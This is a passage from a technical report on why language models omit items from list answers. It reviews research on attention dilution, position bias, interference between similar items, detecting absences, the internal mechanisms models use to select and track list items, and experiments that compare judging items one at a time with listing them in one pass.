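| 500 | 0.91 | 95.8% | 95.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 75.2% | 75.2% |
| 2,500 | 0.19 | 43.8% | 52.8% |
| 5,000 | 0.06 | 18.8% | 38.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.2% | 20.2% |

The conventional system also declined steeply, so much of the difficulty came from the added documents, many of which resembled the right answer. But on HotpotQA, another set of questions, the conventional system still found 79.5% of the right documents among 10,000, while BlockSearch found 0.5%. The task was clearly still possible there, so dilution is a much better explanation for the language model's failure.

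Repairing attention also restored most of the lost performance. When Gollapudi and colleagues passed only the 256 best-scoring documents to the later layers, BlockSearch found 78.5% on HotpotQA. This is strong evidence that dilution caused the failure in this model, though weaker evidence about large commercial models. Gemini 3 Flash fell from 95.0% to 16.2% on MS MARCO, but the conventional system fell almost as far.

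Another repair is to make the gap between scores grow with the input. Scalable-Softmax, which Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, proposed, multiplies every score by s ln n, where s is a number that the model learns. The weight of an item with a gap g over equal competitors becomes

n^(sg) / (n^(sg) + n − 1)

If sg is greater than 1, the attention weight approaches one as the list grows. With s = 0.43 and the same gap of 5, the weight is 0.96 among 16 items and over 0.999 among 1,000. If sg is less than 1, the weight still falls towards zero, so the model has to learn a large enough gap.

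Nakanishi chose the logarithm after letting a model learn a separate multiplier for each input length and finding that the multipliers followed a logarithmic curve. With Scalable-Softmax, a 162-million-parameter model trained on 1,024-token sequences retrieved a seven-digit number fairly accurately from inputs about ten times as long. The model with ordinary softmax failed beyond short inputs. Nakanishi also changed how both models represented position, without retraining them, and this hurt the ordinary model even on short inputs. Some of Scalable-Softmax's advantage may therefore come from tolerating that change better. Switching to Scalable-Softmax late in training or afterwards helped less than using it from the start.

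In BlockSearch, Scalable-Softmax raised the score on HotpotQA with 10,000 documents from 0.5% to 56.8%. Attention was still diluted, with the right document's share rising from 0.2% to about 2% in the layer that Gollapudi and colleagues examined.

Later work suggests that no single multiplier suits every case. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, show that the multiplier a head needs depends on how many competitors score close to the best item, and that ln n is right for only some patterns of scores. *AdaRoPE* (2026) argues for a separate adjustment for each head. In *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026), logarithmic scaling on inputs of 16,000 tokens raised one model's scores on three tests from 99%, 92% and 17% to 100%, 98% and 19%. The lowest score barely improved, so dilution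 was probably not the model's main problem on that test.

When attention dilution does cause omissions, it is a capability limit built into the model. A user cannot change the softmax function through the prompt, but splitting the list into shorter parts leaves fewer items competing for attention.

### When spread-out attention is enough

Some questions about sets do not require an attention head to focus on one item. *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention* (Zsámboki, Levi and colleagues, 2026) studies the set-complement task, in which a model reads some members of a known set and must give equal probability to every member it has not read. A model continuing a list from a known set has a similar problem, since it must choose a member it has not yet written.

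They analysed a network with a single attention layer that gives every token the same weight, which spreads its attention as widely as possible. The network can still solve the task. The average over all the tokens records which ones were present, and each token it reads lowers its own score in the output.

The guaranteed precision falls as the input gets longer. Zsámboki and colleagues define precision as the margin C by which absent tokens outscore present ones. If the network achieves a margin of C on inputs of one and two tokens and meets a further balance condition, it is guaranteed a margin of 2C/s on inputs of s tokens. If C is 10, for example, the guaranteed margin is 1 for 20 tokens, which makes an absent token about 2.7 times as probable as a present one. For 100 tokens, the margin is 0.2 and the ratio is only 1.2. Absent tokens still rank first, but a model that samples its output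 would often repeat a token.

Averaging over s tokens shrinks each token's contribution to 1/s. A proposed fix, post-normalization, rescales the result to a standard size after the attention step. In tests on sets of nine tokens, networks with this step handled inputs longer than those in training, usually if they had trained on at least three tokens. Post-normalization also helped on the highest-value task of Veličković and colleagues, but results on other artificial languages were mixed.

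These networks are far smaller than a chatbot, and developers have had reasons to avoid post-normalization, which can make training unstable. In theory, this kind of network also needs an internal vector whose number of dimensions is at least the number of possible tokens minus one. That is easy with nine tokens but impossible if every message a customer might write needs its own token, so a real model would need a different method for open-ended items.

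### Items in the middle of the input

An item's position also affects whether a model uses it. In 2023, Liu and colleagues reported that language models used information best when it was near the start or end of a long input and worst when it was in the middle. They called this effect "lost in the middle".

In a list task, this effect should make models skip mostly items in the middle of the list. The IFScale results only partly fit this prediction. Models missed more words from the last third of the list than from the first, which suggests an advantage for early items but no matching advantage for late ones. It is unclear how strong the U-shape remains in the best models of 2026.

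The architecture may be part of the explanation. In *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, Chowdhury (2026) calculates that the U-shape is present before any training. Each token can attend only to earlier ones, so the first tokens feed into every later position, at every layer, and reach the end of the input by many routes. The last token has a direct route through the residual connections. Tokens in the middle have neither advantage, and in an untrained network their influence shrinks rapidly as layers are added. Chowdhury does not claim that training cannot overcome this.

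*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model that also includes positional encoding, which gives the network each token's position. The competing effects of the model's parts often, but not always, produce a U-shape.

Training can produce the same U-shape. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) reports that models trained on tasks requiring recall over long distances favoured early items, while those trained on tasks that mostly tested recent items favoured late ones. Training on both produced the U-shape. On this account, the models adapted to their training tasks and had not lost the information in the middle.

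Training data also contain few examples of connections over long distances. Mohsin and colleagues cite a figure for one large collection of web text, divided into stretches of 2,048 tokens, in which fewer than 20% of the training pairs were more than 1,024 tokens apart. This could explain why models use distant text poorly in general, but not why they use the very beginning well.

These accounts are compatible, since training starts from the architecture's bias and can strengthen or weaken it. None of them involves a preference for short answers. If training on different questions could remove the bias, the omissions would come from the model's training rather than from a permanent limit of the architecture.

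### Items that resemble each other

In the softmax formula, one competitor that scores as high as the target item takes as much attention away from it as about 148 competitors that each score 5 lower. Items that closely resemble the target should therefore cause more errors than a large amount of irrelevant text.

Wang and Sun (2025) tested this in *Unable to Forget* with the task described earlier, in which a model must give the latest of many updated values. The task is based on proactive interference, the psychological term for old information disrupting the recall of newer information. The main experiment used 46 categories, such as "visual art" and "landform", with 3 to 400 updates each.

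Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates. Larger models stayed accurate through more updates, but models that accept longer inputs did no better than others of similar size. Most errors were earlier values of the same category, which is direct evidence of competition between similar items. As the load rose, models also gave more values that had never appeared and more often omitted a category's value.

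This experiment made the input longer as it added updates. Llama 4 Maverick's collapse between two values and 46, reported earlier, came from a second experiment, which kept the input the same and changed only the number of categories to report. Neither input length nor the number of competing values for each category changed, so neither can explain the drop. The model had to track more categories and write a longer answer, and the experiment does not separate these two demands. The result supports a limit on how many things a model can track at once more directly than it supports dilution.

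Telling the models to ignore outdated values helped very little. Saving effort would not explain the wrong values either, because an old value takes about as many tokens to write as the latest one. A capability limit explains them better, at least for models that answer without reasoning first. Wang and Sun left reasoning models out of their analysis of model size because most tests of those models took too long to finish.

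*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) compared proactive interference with the opposite case, in which new information disrupts the recall of older information. Old information disrupted recall more in all 39 models tested. More than 97% of the wrong answers gave no sign of uncertainty, so a user would have little reason to check them. The study does not determine whether the difference comes from the architecture or from training.

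This suggests that near-duplicates are a particular risk in list tasks. If two customers send almost the same refund request, a model may attend to the first again instead of the second, and skip the second as if it were already copied.

### Finding what is not there

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave each model a document and a copy with about 10% of the lines removed, and asked it to list the missing lines. This task is a set difference, which a simple program can compute without error. The 4,302 cases used poems, number sequences, and proposed code changes, and averaged about 5,000 tokens.

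The best of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, reached an average F1 of 71.2%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 69.6% with reasoning and 66.9% without, and GPT-4o reached 42.0%. No model exceeded 40% on code, the hardest material.

Fu and colleagues then reversed the task for three models by inserting lines from Harry Potter into the poems and code at the same rate. The models found the added lines with F1 scores of about 99.5% for poems and at least 86.2% for code. Fu and colleagues suggest that a removed line is harder to find because attention can only select tokens that exist, and a gap contains none.

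To test this, they marked each gap with either the words "missing line" or a row of ten underscores. The table gives the average F1 over all three kinds of material.

| Model | No marker | "Missing line" | Underscores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9% | 83.3% | 81.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2% | 62.1% | 54.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 35.5% | 52.1% | 46.5% |

The average gain was 35.7% in relative terms, or about 16 percentage points. This large gain does not show that attention was the obstacle, because the markers show how many lines are missing and where to look, which would make the task easier for any reader, whatever its method. GPT-4.1 mini also stayed near 50% with the gaps marked, so finding the gap was only part of its problem.

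The comparison with inserted lines has a similar weakness. A sentence from Harry Potter looks out of place in a poem, so a model can spot it without comparing the two versions. A fairer test would insert lines from another part of the same poem or from a similar poem.

A model could also detect a missing line by taking each line of the original, which it can still read, and searching for its copy. The claim that a gap gives the model nothing to attend to is therefore too strong as a general statement. When a line has no copy, ordinary softmax still has to distribute all of its weight, so the attention head returns a mixture of imperfect matches, and the model has to detect that none of them is right. Some models can avoid this. Gollapudi and colleagues describe one, gpt-oss, whose softmax has an extra term that absorbs unneeded weight, so a head can return almost nothing. The set-complement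 network of Zsámboki and colleagues also identifies absent items without any markers.

More plausibly, detecting absence takes a lot of work. One search may be enough to find a line that looks out of place, but finding every missing line means checking each line of the original, and the poems had between 100 and 1,000 lines. Similar lines would make each check less reliable, which might be one reason code was so hard.

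Reasoning gives a model room to make more checks, but it raised F1 by only 7.9% in relative terms for the two models tested with and without it, and it added about 8,000 tokens per case. This suggests that the number of checks is not the only problem. Fu and colleagues suspect that models use the extra tokens to rewrite the document instead of checking it systematically.

Checking facts separately can catch omissions that an overall judgement misses. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) extends the problem to clinical notes, where the missing fact has no fixed wording. In one example, a model that judged notes as a whole passed three versions of the same note, but a fact-by-fact check found a fact missing even from the supposedly complete version. A physician who independently judged the note agreed.

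Newer models still often miss that part of an object is absent from an image. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 452 pictures from which an essential part of an object had been removed. The models correctly answered that the part was not visible in 39.6% to 70.1% of cases, compared with 97.6% for human annotators. They had no original picture for comparison and may have relied on what the objects normally look like, so the result is only loosely comparable to results on missing lines of text.

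### Repeating items that are already listed

In *Attention Overflow*, Sileo (2024) gave models a shuffled set with one member removed, such as the numbers from 1 to 8 without 2, and asked them to reply with only the missing member, without explanation. Most of them, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did fairly well on number sets with fewer than 128 members. Sileo reports that they began to suggest numbers already in the list at around 100 items, and that these repetitions rose sharply in every model beyond 256 items.

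Sileo also gave the models a long list of films that someone had watched and asked for another. Many films would have been reasonable answers, so the useful measure is how often a model suggested one already on the list. Again, the models made this mistake more often when the list was longer.

Checking a named item was easier. When Sileo asked Llama 3 8B whether a particular number was in the list, it answered correctly about 75% of the time on lists of fewer than 1,024 items. This is far from reliable, since guessing would give 50%, but it suggests that part of the difficulty lies in finding a candidate and comparing it with the whole list in one step. Sileo proposed that models have too few layers to make all these comparisons, but did not examine the attention heads to confirm it.

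A preference for short answers cannot explain the repetitions, because repeating a number from the list makes the answer no shorter than giving the missing one. Fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on lists of fewer than 256 numbers improved its results on similar lists, but not on longer lists or other kinds of items. Training therefore corrected at least part of the failure on shorter lists, but the failure on longer lists looks like a limit under this procedure. A model that could sort the numbers in writing before answering might not have the same limit.

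## How the network selects items and keeps track of those already listed

To list the refund requests among 100 messages, a model has to pick out the ones that qualify and keep track of which it has already written. Researchers have found parts of both processes inside models, mostly through activation patching. They run a model on two prompts, copy some internal values from the first run into the second, and check whether the second answer changes as predicted. If it does, the model uses those values for the task. Reading a value out of the network is weaker evidence, because a network can hold information it never uses.

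### Heads that carry the condition

An attention head scores each earlier token by comparing a query with that token's key. The query is a list of numbers, computed at the current token, that encodes what kind of information to attend to, and the key encodes what information is present at the earlier token.

Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, looked for attention heads whose query holds the condition of a filtering task. They gave Llama-70B, an open model from Meta, a short list and then a question, such as which item is a fruit. They saved the queries at the end of that prompt and copied them into a run where the model had to find the vehicle in a different list. The heads then attended to the fruit in the second list, and the model usually named it instead of the vehicle. The researchers searched all the model's heads and found 79,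 fewer than 2%, that together produced this effect, which they called filter heads.

They found these heads using questions about kinds of object, then tested the same heads on other conditions. The table gives the share of cases in which the copied condition determined the answer.

| Condition | Copied condition decided the answer |
|---|---|
| Kind of object | 86.3% |
| Person's profession | 83.6% |
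| Country of a landmark | 57.6% |
| Person's nationality | 50.4% |
| Rhyme | 4.1% |

The encoding also worked across languages and list formats. It still worked in 80% of cases when the first list contained no matching item, so it holds the condition rather than a particular answer. Adding the queries for "fruit" and "vehicle" produced a query for "fruit or vehicle", which succeeded 65% of the time. The heads handle meaning but not spelling or sound, so a task such as finding words with a double letter, which Chen and colleagues used, probably depends on other parts of the model.

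The model needs the filter heads to select an item. When Sen Sharma and colleagues disabled them, its accuracy at picking one item fell to 22.5%, compared with 99.6% when they disabled the same number of random heads. Its accuracy at counting the matching items barely fell, to 89.8%, when they disabled the heads found for that task. The model must therefore have another way to count matches, which the researchers did not identify.

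These experiments used lists of up to about eight items, and the model always gave a single answer. In the refund task, it would have to find the next match after the one it just wrote, 40 times. In the closest tests, the model had to find the first or last match in a list. Filter heads were essential there too, but the copied condition no longer transferred well to other tasks, possibly because the query mixed the condition with information about order. Filter heads probably also help the model write a complete list, but this is an inference.

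### Marking each item while reading it

Copying the queries had almost no effect when the question came before the list. Sen Sharma and colleagues suspected that, with this order, the model checks each item while reading it and stores the result with the item. This is possible only if the condition comes before the items, because attention reaches only earlier tokens.

They tested this by marking the wrong item as a match. They replaced every item's stored values with values from runs that had asked different questions, chosen so that only one item was marked as a match. They also replaced the values at the end of the prompt with values from yet another question. The model selected the marked item, although it fit neither the original question nor the one whose values were copied into the end of the prompt. When the question came after the list, marking items this way had little influence.

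The cause of an omission could therefore depend on where the instruction appears. If the instruction comes first, the model may fail to mark a refund request while reading it, leaving no mark for a later head to find. If the instruction comes last, a request may match the query poorly or lose attention to other messages. Sen Sharma and colleagues did not test which order leads to fewer omissions. The two methods overlap, because filter heads still carry some information about the condition when the instruction comes first.

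### Promoting every answer, then suppressing the old ones

To list items, a model must also avoid repeating itself. Yan and Jia (2025) studied this in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* by asking Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, two small open models, to name from memory three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor.

Yan and Jia translated the output of each layer into scores for the tokens in the model's vocabulary, to see which words the layer favoured. They looked separately at attention and at the feed-forward layers, which process each token without looking at the others. To write the next city, the models went through roughly these steps:

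1. In the middle layers, attention brings the name of the country to the end of the text.
2. The feed-forward layers use it to raise the scores of all three cities, including those already in the answer.
3. From about layer 28 of 32, attention finds the cities already written and lowers their scores.
4. The feed-forward layers lower those scores further, and the final layers raise the remaining cities.

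For each city, the model promotes the full set again and suppresses the cities it finds in its own answer. It doesn't keep a shrinking list of cities still to write.

An example with invented scores shows how this could make the model skip an item. Suppose a question about American cities has five correct answers: Chicago, San Francisco, San Diego, Seattle and Tulsa. The model always writes the token with the highest score, and suppression subtracts 7 points from the score of a token the model has already used.

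| Next token | Score before the list | Score after three cities |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 10 | 3 |
| San | 9 | 2 |
| Seattle | 8 | 1 |
| End of list | 6 | 6 |
| Tulsa | 5 | 5 |

The model lists Chicago, San Francisco and Seattle, then stops. It omits Tulsa because the city's promotion was weaker than the signal to end the list, and San Diego because the suppression intended for San Francisco acted on "San", the first token of both names.

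Real models often name both cities, so their suppression must be more precise than this. Yan and Jia measured only the first token of each answer and did not test names that start with the same token. If suppression sometimes extends to similar items, it could also explain why a model skips a refund request that closely resembles one it has already copied.

Yan and Jia inferred the order of promotion and suppression by reading scores out of the layers, and they also intervened on the model. When they scrambled the internal values for the country or the earlier cities and then restored parts of them, the probability of the next answer changed by around 55 percentage points. When they blocked attention to the earlier cities, the feed-forward layers suppressed those cities less and also promoted new ones less, so earlier answers help the model recall new cities as well as avoid repeating old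 ones.

Promotion and suppression may not be separate parts, either. Heads that often promoted answers also tended to suppress them, so a change that reduced repetition might weaken recall. Yan and Jia kept only cases in which all three answers were correct, so their study explains how a model completes a short list correctly. Using it to explain either failure in the example is extrapolation.

### An inhibition signal that gets crowded

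An older paper, *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024), did examine failures, using GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that is tiny by current standards. In its "laundry list" task, a text lists 3 to 20 objects, then repeats all but one in a different order. The model has to supply the missing object, which is the only member of the set difference between the two lists.

The model uses a "mover" head to copy an object into the answer, and "inhibition" heads send the mover head a signal that marks which objects to avoid. This signal depends on an object's position in the list, not on what the object is. Merullo and colleagues found that a few directions in the model's internal vectors carry most of the signal. They controlled it by setting its values along three of these directions, and recorded which object the mover head attended to for each of 9,261 combinations.

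With few objects, each position in the list had its own region in this three-dimensional space. As the list grew, the regions became thinner, and at around nine or ten objects they began to break up. A small error in the signal could then point the mover head to the wrong object.

Merullo and colleagues next set the signal to the region for the correct object. Accuracy rose from 64% to 86% with three objects, and to about 51% with eight, roughly the unaltered model's accuracy with four. The gains were smaller on longer lists, as expected if the space was running out of capacity.

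The model therefore did not use all the room available in this space. It did not produce the right signal by itself, and the researchers could supply it only because they knew which object was missing. The model's capability seems limited both by poor control of this signal and by crowding in the space. A preference for short answers plays no role here, since every answer is a single object.

The limit of nine or ten objects applies to GPT-2 small. In Sileo's similar task, newer models began to repeat listed items only at around 100 items. The cause could be the same kind of crowding at a larger scale or attention dilution, but nobody has looked for this inhibition space in those models.

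### Copying the next line

When a model copies a list in order, it can use a simpler method, in which an induction head finds an earlier place where the current token appeared and copies what came after it. If the model has just written "Garcia", the head finds "Garcia" in the original list and copies the next name. The last name written marks the model's place in the list, so the model doesn't need a count. Merullo and colleagues shuffled the second list of objects partly so that GPT-2 could not rely on this method.

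The method can fail when an entry is repeated. If "Garcia" is on lines 5 and 30, a head that finds the later one while the model is copying line 5 will make the model continue from line 31 and skip 25 lines. If the head finds the earlier one while the model is copying line 30, the model will go back and repeat those 25 lines. A longer match, such as one that includes the full name or line number, would remove the ambiguity.

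Models can sometimes tell identical words apart by their context. In *France or Spain or Germany or France*, Boguraev, Yao and Mahowald (2026) tested 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters on sentences such as one about someone who will study philosophy in France or Spain, or mathematics in Germany or France. Most of the models repeated "France" at the end of a summary of those options, but not after a plain list of countries. When the researchers copied the internal values of one "France" into an ambiguous one, the model became more likely to continue with the subject paired with the copied "France", so the values for each "France" included information about its context.

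Boguraev and colleagues also observed that induction heads attended much more to the repeated country when the context justified it. In a customer list, this might help a model distinguish two people named Garcia if their orders differ. It would help less with two identical lines, even though a model asked for every line must copy both.

### Keeping a place in the list

Two studies from late 2026 show more directly how models keep their place, and both made a model skip items on purpose.

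In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) showed Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that reads images as well as text, strips of around six panels, each with a letter inside a shape. They asked for the letter inside every heart, and the model listed the letters from left to right, separated by commas.

The researchers tested whether the model stores, at each comma, a count of the letters written, the set of panels it has finished with, or the position it has reached. They copied the internal state from a run that had just listed panels 2 and 4 into a run on another image, with hearts in panels 1, 2, 3 and 6. If the state held a count of two, the model would continue with the third heart, in panel 3. If it held a set, the model would continue with panel 1, and if it held a position, with panel 6, the first heart after panel 4.

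The model jumped to panel 6 in 98.4% of cases. Gandikota and colleagues call this stored position a cursor. States from earlier layers behaved like a count, but states from the layers that guide the next choice behaved like a position. A single wrong cursor therefore made the model skip three correct answers at once.

In another experiment, the researchers moved the cursor by just one panel. The model sets its cursor by matching the last letter it wrote to a panel in the image. The researchers altered the input to the heads that do this matching, so that the letter seemed to be one panel further right. The model then skipped the next heart in 84.2% of cases. It never did so when they altered random heads instead.

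A model can return to an item it skipped. Gandikota and colleagues started some answers out of order to see whether the model would go back. When they had written only the second letter, the model continued with the third in 92.8% of cases and returned to the first in 2.6%. But when no matching panels were left to the right, it usually went back for one that had been skipped. If text models work the same way, a model that skips line 22 would tend to continue from line 23 and could return to line 22 only at the end, if it didn't stop first.

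The decision to stop also depended on a group of heads. When the researchers changed the output of these heads, the model continued a finished list in every case and ended an unfinished one in 96.8% of cases. The cut-off answer described at the start of the report could therefore come from the decision to stop alone, even in a model that can locate the next item.

Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) found a similar process in text in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*. They scattered up to ten records, each with a city and a score, through passages of about 10,000 tokens, and studied two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. When the models had to state the number of records immediately, certain heads spread their attention over all the records. When the models first listed the records in their reasoning, other heads attended to one record at a time, usually the next one to be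 listed. This supports the earlier point that attention dilution should do less harm to a list written in order than to an answer about the whole list.

Disabling the heads that fetch the next record raised the rate of wrong next items by 60 percentage points in Qwen and 80 in Gemma, compared with 10 and 7 for random heads. Qwen had many redundant heads of this kind. It still found the next record in nine of ten cases with the top 64 disabled, but in only four of ten with the top 128 disabled. One faulty head is unlikely to explain a skipped item in a model like this.

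Shan and colleagues then copied the model's state from a later item to an earlier one in lists without numbers. If the state from the sixth record replaced the state from the fifth, for example, the model should go straight to the seventh. Qwen skipped a record this way in 24 of 30 trials and Gemma in 21, compared with none and two, respectively, in control trials. After a skip, the models almost always continued with the next record rather than immediately returning to the missing one. Copying a state from an earlier item to a later one made the models repeat the record they had just listed.

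The copied state contained both the record and the model's progress through the list. The models may keep a running count or continue from the last record the state describes. Either would cause a skip, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two.

### Counting only when told to

A model could also check a list by counting, such as by noticing that it has written 39 refund requests when there should be 40. *Sequential Enumeration in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zorzi and Testolin, 2025) tested how well models count and whether they do so without being told to. The study used five main models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 70B. One task was to say how many times a word or letter appeared in a sequence, and the other was to write a word or letter a given number of times. The numbers ranged from 10 to 100.

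The instructions came in four versions. One told the model to count openly, with numbers or other marks. Another said nothing about counting, a third allowed it to count only "in your mind", and the last prohibited counting.

When told to count explicitly, the best commercial models were nearly perfect at writing the right number of items. They were much less accurate at counting items in a given sequence, even with the same instruction. Without that instruction, no model counted systematically, and errors grew with the number. The commercial models still came fairly close, as if they were estimating.

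This partly fits a learned policy, because the models had an ability they did not use until asked. But counting openly adds text to the answer, which changes the procedure. Silent counting is a fairer comparison because the instruction allowed no visible marks. Accuracy was slightly higher with that instruction than with none. This is a small sign of unused ability, though the instruction may also have led reasoning models such as GPT-5 to reason for longer before answering.

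Hou and colleagues also examined the activity inside Llama 70B while it wrote sequences. During silent counting, the main patterns in its last layer changed steadily with each item, like a rough counter. During open counting, this steady change mostly disappeared, and the strongest pattern dipped at multiples of ten. The researchers infer that the written numbers replaced the internal counter, since the model only has to write the number that follows the last one. They did not test whether altering the counter would change the output, so the counter may accompany the writing without controlling it.

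Llama also tended to write too many items when asked for a specific number. Hou and colleagues suggest that it has no reliable way to compare its internal count with the target. In a list task, this kind of failure could make a model stop too early as well as too late.

More recent results show that models can count short lists well. In *The Position Curse* (2026), Qwen3.5 models with at least 4 billion parameters were at least 94% accurate on sequences of up to 20 items. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) found that three models could count identical items only up to limits of 89, 115 and 352. The same models looked up entries perfectly in tables of up to 1,000 entries. They also did well on three step-by-step tasks in which each intermediate result could be put into words. In seven of nine tests, accuracy had not collapsed at 320 steps, the longest version.

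A model therefore seems to keep its place better when it can name each item than when it has to count identical ones. This also fits the cursor, which stores a position rather than a total. For the refund task, this suggests numbering the messages and having the model give the number of each one it lists. Each line of the answer would then show the model where to continue and show a reader how far it got. None of these studies measured whether numbering reduces omissions in a filtering task, where gaps in the numbers are normal, so a missing message doesn't stand out.

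### Tracing a real omission

Most of these findings come from runs in which the model answered correctly until researchers interfered. Sen Sharma and colleagues tested filter heads on questions the model got right, and Shan and colleagues copied states only between complete lists. Merullo and colleagues did correct real failures, but in each one the model had chosen the wrong single object, not left an item out of a longer answer.

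Gandikota and colleagues made Qwen3-VL skip panels and stop early by altering particular heads, and they suggest that their findings may help explain why models skip objects in long descriptions. But these studies did not identify a component that causes an unaltered model to omit items from a longer answer, such as ten of 40 refund requests.

None of the interventions used a list of more than 20 items, and the largest model tested was Llama 70B. Omissions on longer lists may have other causes. The leading commercial models may also work differently, and outsiders cannot examine them in this way.

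Errors in selecting items or keeping track of its place could make a model skip something even if it has no tendency to save effort. Training, however, could make the heads that control stopping end a list early whether or not the model has lost its place. Researchers therefore couldn't tell a capability limit from a learned policy just by finding the component behind an omission. They would also have to show whether the model can complete the list when that component works correctly.

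## Judging items one by one against listing them in one pass

Repairing a component inside a model requires access to its internal values, but a simpler experiment works with any model. If a model recognises every qualifying item when asked about each one separately but omits some from its own list, the omissions come from the way it had to answer, not from the items. Chen and colleagues made this comparison by keeping the model and the items the same and changing only the form of the answer.

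### The same items, listed and judged

For each of 240 tasks, Chen and colleagues chose 15 English words and one of four conditions: the word contains a double letter, has at least eight letters, contains "th", or ends in "s". Between 2 and 13 words met the condition in each task, with an average of about five. A program can check these conditions without error, so the correct answers are known.

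The listing prompt contained all 15 words and an instruction to list every one that met the condition. The judging prompt contained one word and a yes-or-no question about whether it met the condition, so each task took 15 calls. In both versions, the model always wrote the most probable token and used no test-time reasoning. A matching set of 240 tasks used whole numbers, with conditions such as being even, prime or divisible by three.

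The table gives F1 for Qwen2.5, a family of open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

| Model | Words, listing | Words, judging | Numbers, listing | Numbers, judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 1.00 |

Larger models were better at both listing and judging, so the gap between the two on words stayed at about 0.29 for the two largest. Judging beat listing in all ten open models that did the word tasks, by margins from 0.04 in Mistral 7B to 0.34 in Phi-4.

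The result is clearer for the number lists. The 7B and 72B models judged practically every number correctly one by one, but their lists scored only 0.70 and 0.79.

On the words, the models also made many mistakes when judging, because spelling is hard for them. They read tokens that often span several letters instead of seeing the letters directly. *CharBench* (2025) reports average accuracies of 43.6% and 32.3% on some letter-level tasks. Tokenization explains only part of this difficulty. In *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), success on a word correlated at −0.45 with its number of letters, holding the number of tokens constant, but at only −0.11 with its number of tokens, holding the number of letters constant. *CharBench* also found only a weak link between tokenization and errors in counting letters, though models were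 worse at questions about a letter's position when the letter was inside a long token.

That may be one reason the 72B model's lists scored 0.73 for words of at least eight letters and only 0.32 for words ending in "s". The second score is also lower because few words end in "s", so each wrong word counts for more. Difficulty with spelling affects both listing and judging, so it can't explain the gap between them unless it hurts listing more. A gap remains in the number lists, where spelling plays no role.

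### Missed words and wrong words

Chen and colleagues' figures suggest that wrong inclusions were at least as common as omissions for the 15-word lists, although they call omission the dominant error and do not report precision for those lists. In its usual chat format, Qwen2.5-7B listed 5.5 words on average, while the correct lists averaged 4.9, so on average it included more wrong words than it omitted correct ones. A program that returned all 15 words would have an F1 of a little under 0.5, about the same as the 72B model.

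The only recall figures for these lists come from a side experiment, in which the models sampled their tokens with some randomness.

| Model | Recall, one list | Recall, 16 lists merged | Recall, judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The two methods differ much more in omissions than in F1 score. The 72B model left out 46% of the qualifying words when it wrote a list and about 2% when it judged each word.

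A model can also reach high recall by accepting too many items. Qwen2.5-7B did this to some extent, since it accepted 95% of the qualifying words but only 73.5% of its judgements were correct. The 72B model was correct in 88.4% of its judgements, so accepting too many words explains much less of its result.

The merged lists show that the 72B model missed some words repeatedly. If every qualifying word had the same chance of being in each list, two lists together would contain 79% of the words, and 16 would contain practically all of them. They actually contained 64% and 84%. Asking the same question repeatedly is therefore a poor way to find the missing words. Making 16 lists also takes one more call than judging all 15 words one by one, and the merged list includes the wrong words from every list.

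Omissions were the main error in another of the paper's tasks, where Qwen2.5-14B had to list every whole number that fitted a description such as "between 20 and 80, divisible by 3 or by 5". Its answers had a precision of 0.987 and a recall of 0.926, so it rarely wrote a wrong number but left out about one in 14 of the right ones. The mix of errors seems to depend on how hard it is to judge a single item, since a model that often misjudges items will include many wrong ones. When it rarely misjudges them, most of its errors are omissions.

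### A checkbox for every word

A model that writes a free list has to copy the qualifying words, leave out the rest, and decide when to stop. To test how much this contributes to skipped words, Chen and colleagues asked the three smaller Qwen models to write out all 15 words and mark each as true or false. The model then doesn't have to decide when to stop, because the answer is complete only when every word has a mark.

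This raised F1 from 0.21 to 0.30 for the 3B model, from 0.34 to 0.36 for the 7B model, and from 0.40 to 0.53 for the 14B model. The free lists scored lower here than in the main experiment, partly because the limit on output length was different. All three models still scored 0.23 to 0.30 lower than when they judged words separately, so stopping too early can't explain that part of the gap.

Copying was a problem mainly for the smallest model. In its free lists, 42% of the words were not among the 15 it had seen, compared with 5% for the 7B model and 1% for the 14B model. The 7B model's small gain is hard to interpret because about 12% of its checkbox answers were not in a readable format.

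Chen and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap at 14B to "set construction". The name is odd, because a model that marks every word as true or false has to make 15 judgements in one answer but doesn't have to construct a set. A further experiment tested that step separately by asking for a yes or no on every word in a single call.

| Model | Free list | Yes or no for every word, one call | One call per word |
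|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.405 | 0.471 | 0.646 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.475 | 0.590 | 0.734 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.483 | 0.714 | 0.718 |

For the 7B model, most of the gap between judging words one by one and listing them in one pass came from having to judge the words together. The 72B model judged 15 words in one call as well as it judged them separately. Almost all of its gap came from writing a free list instead of a label for each word.

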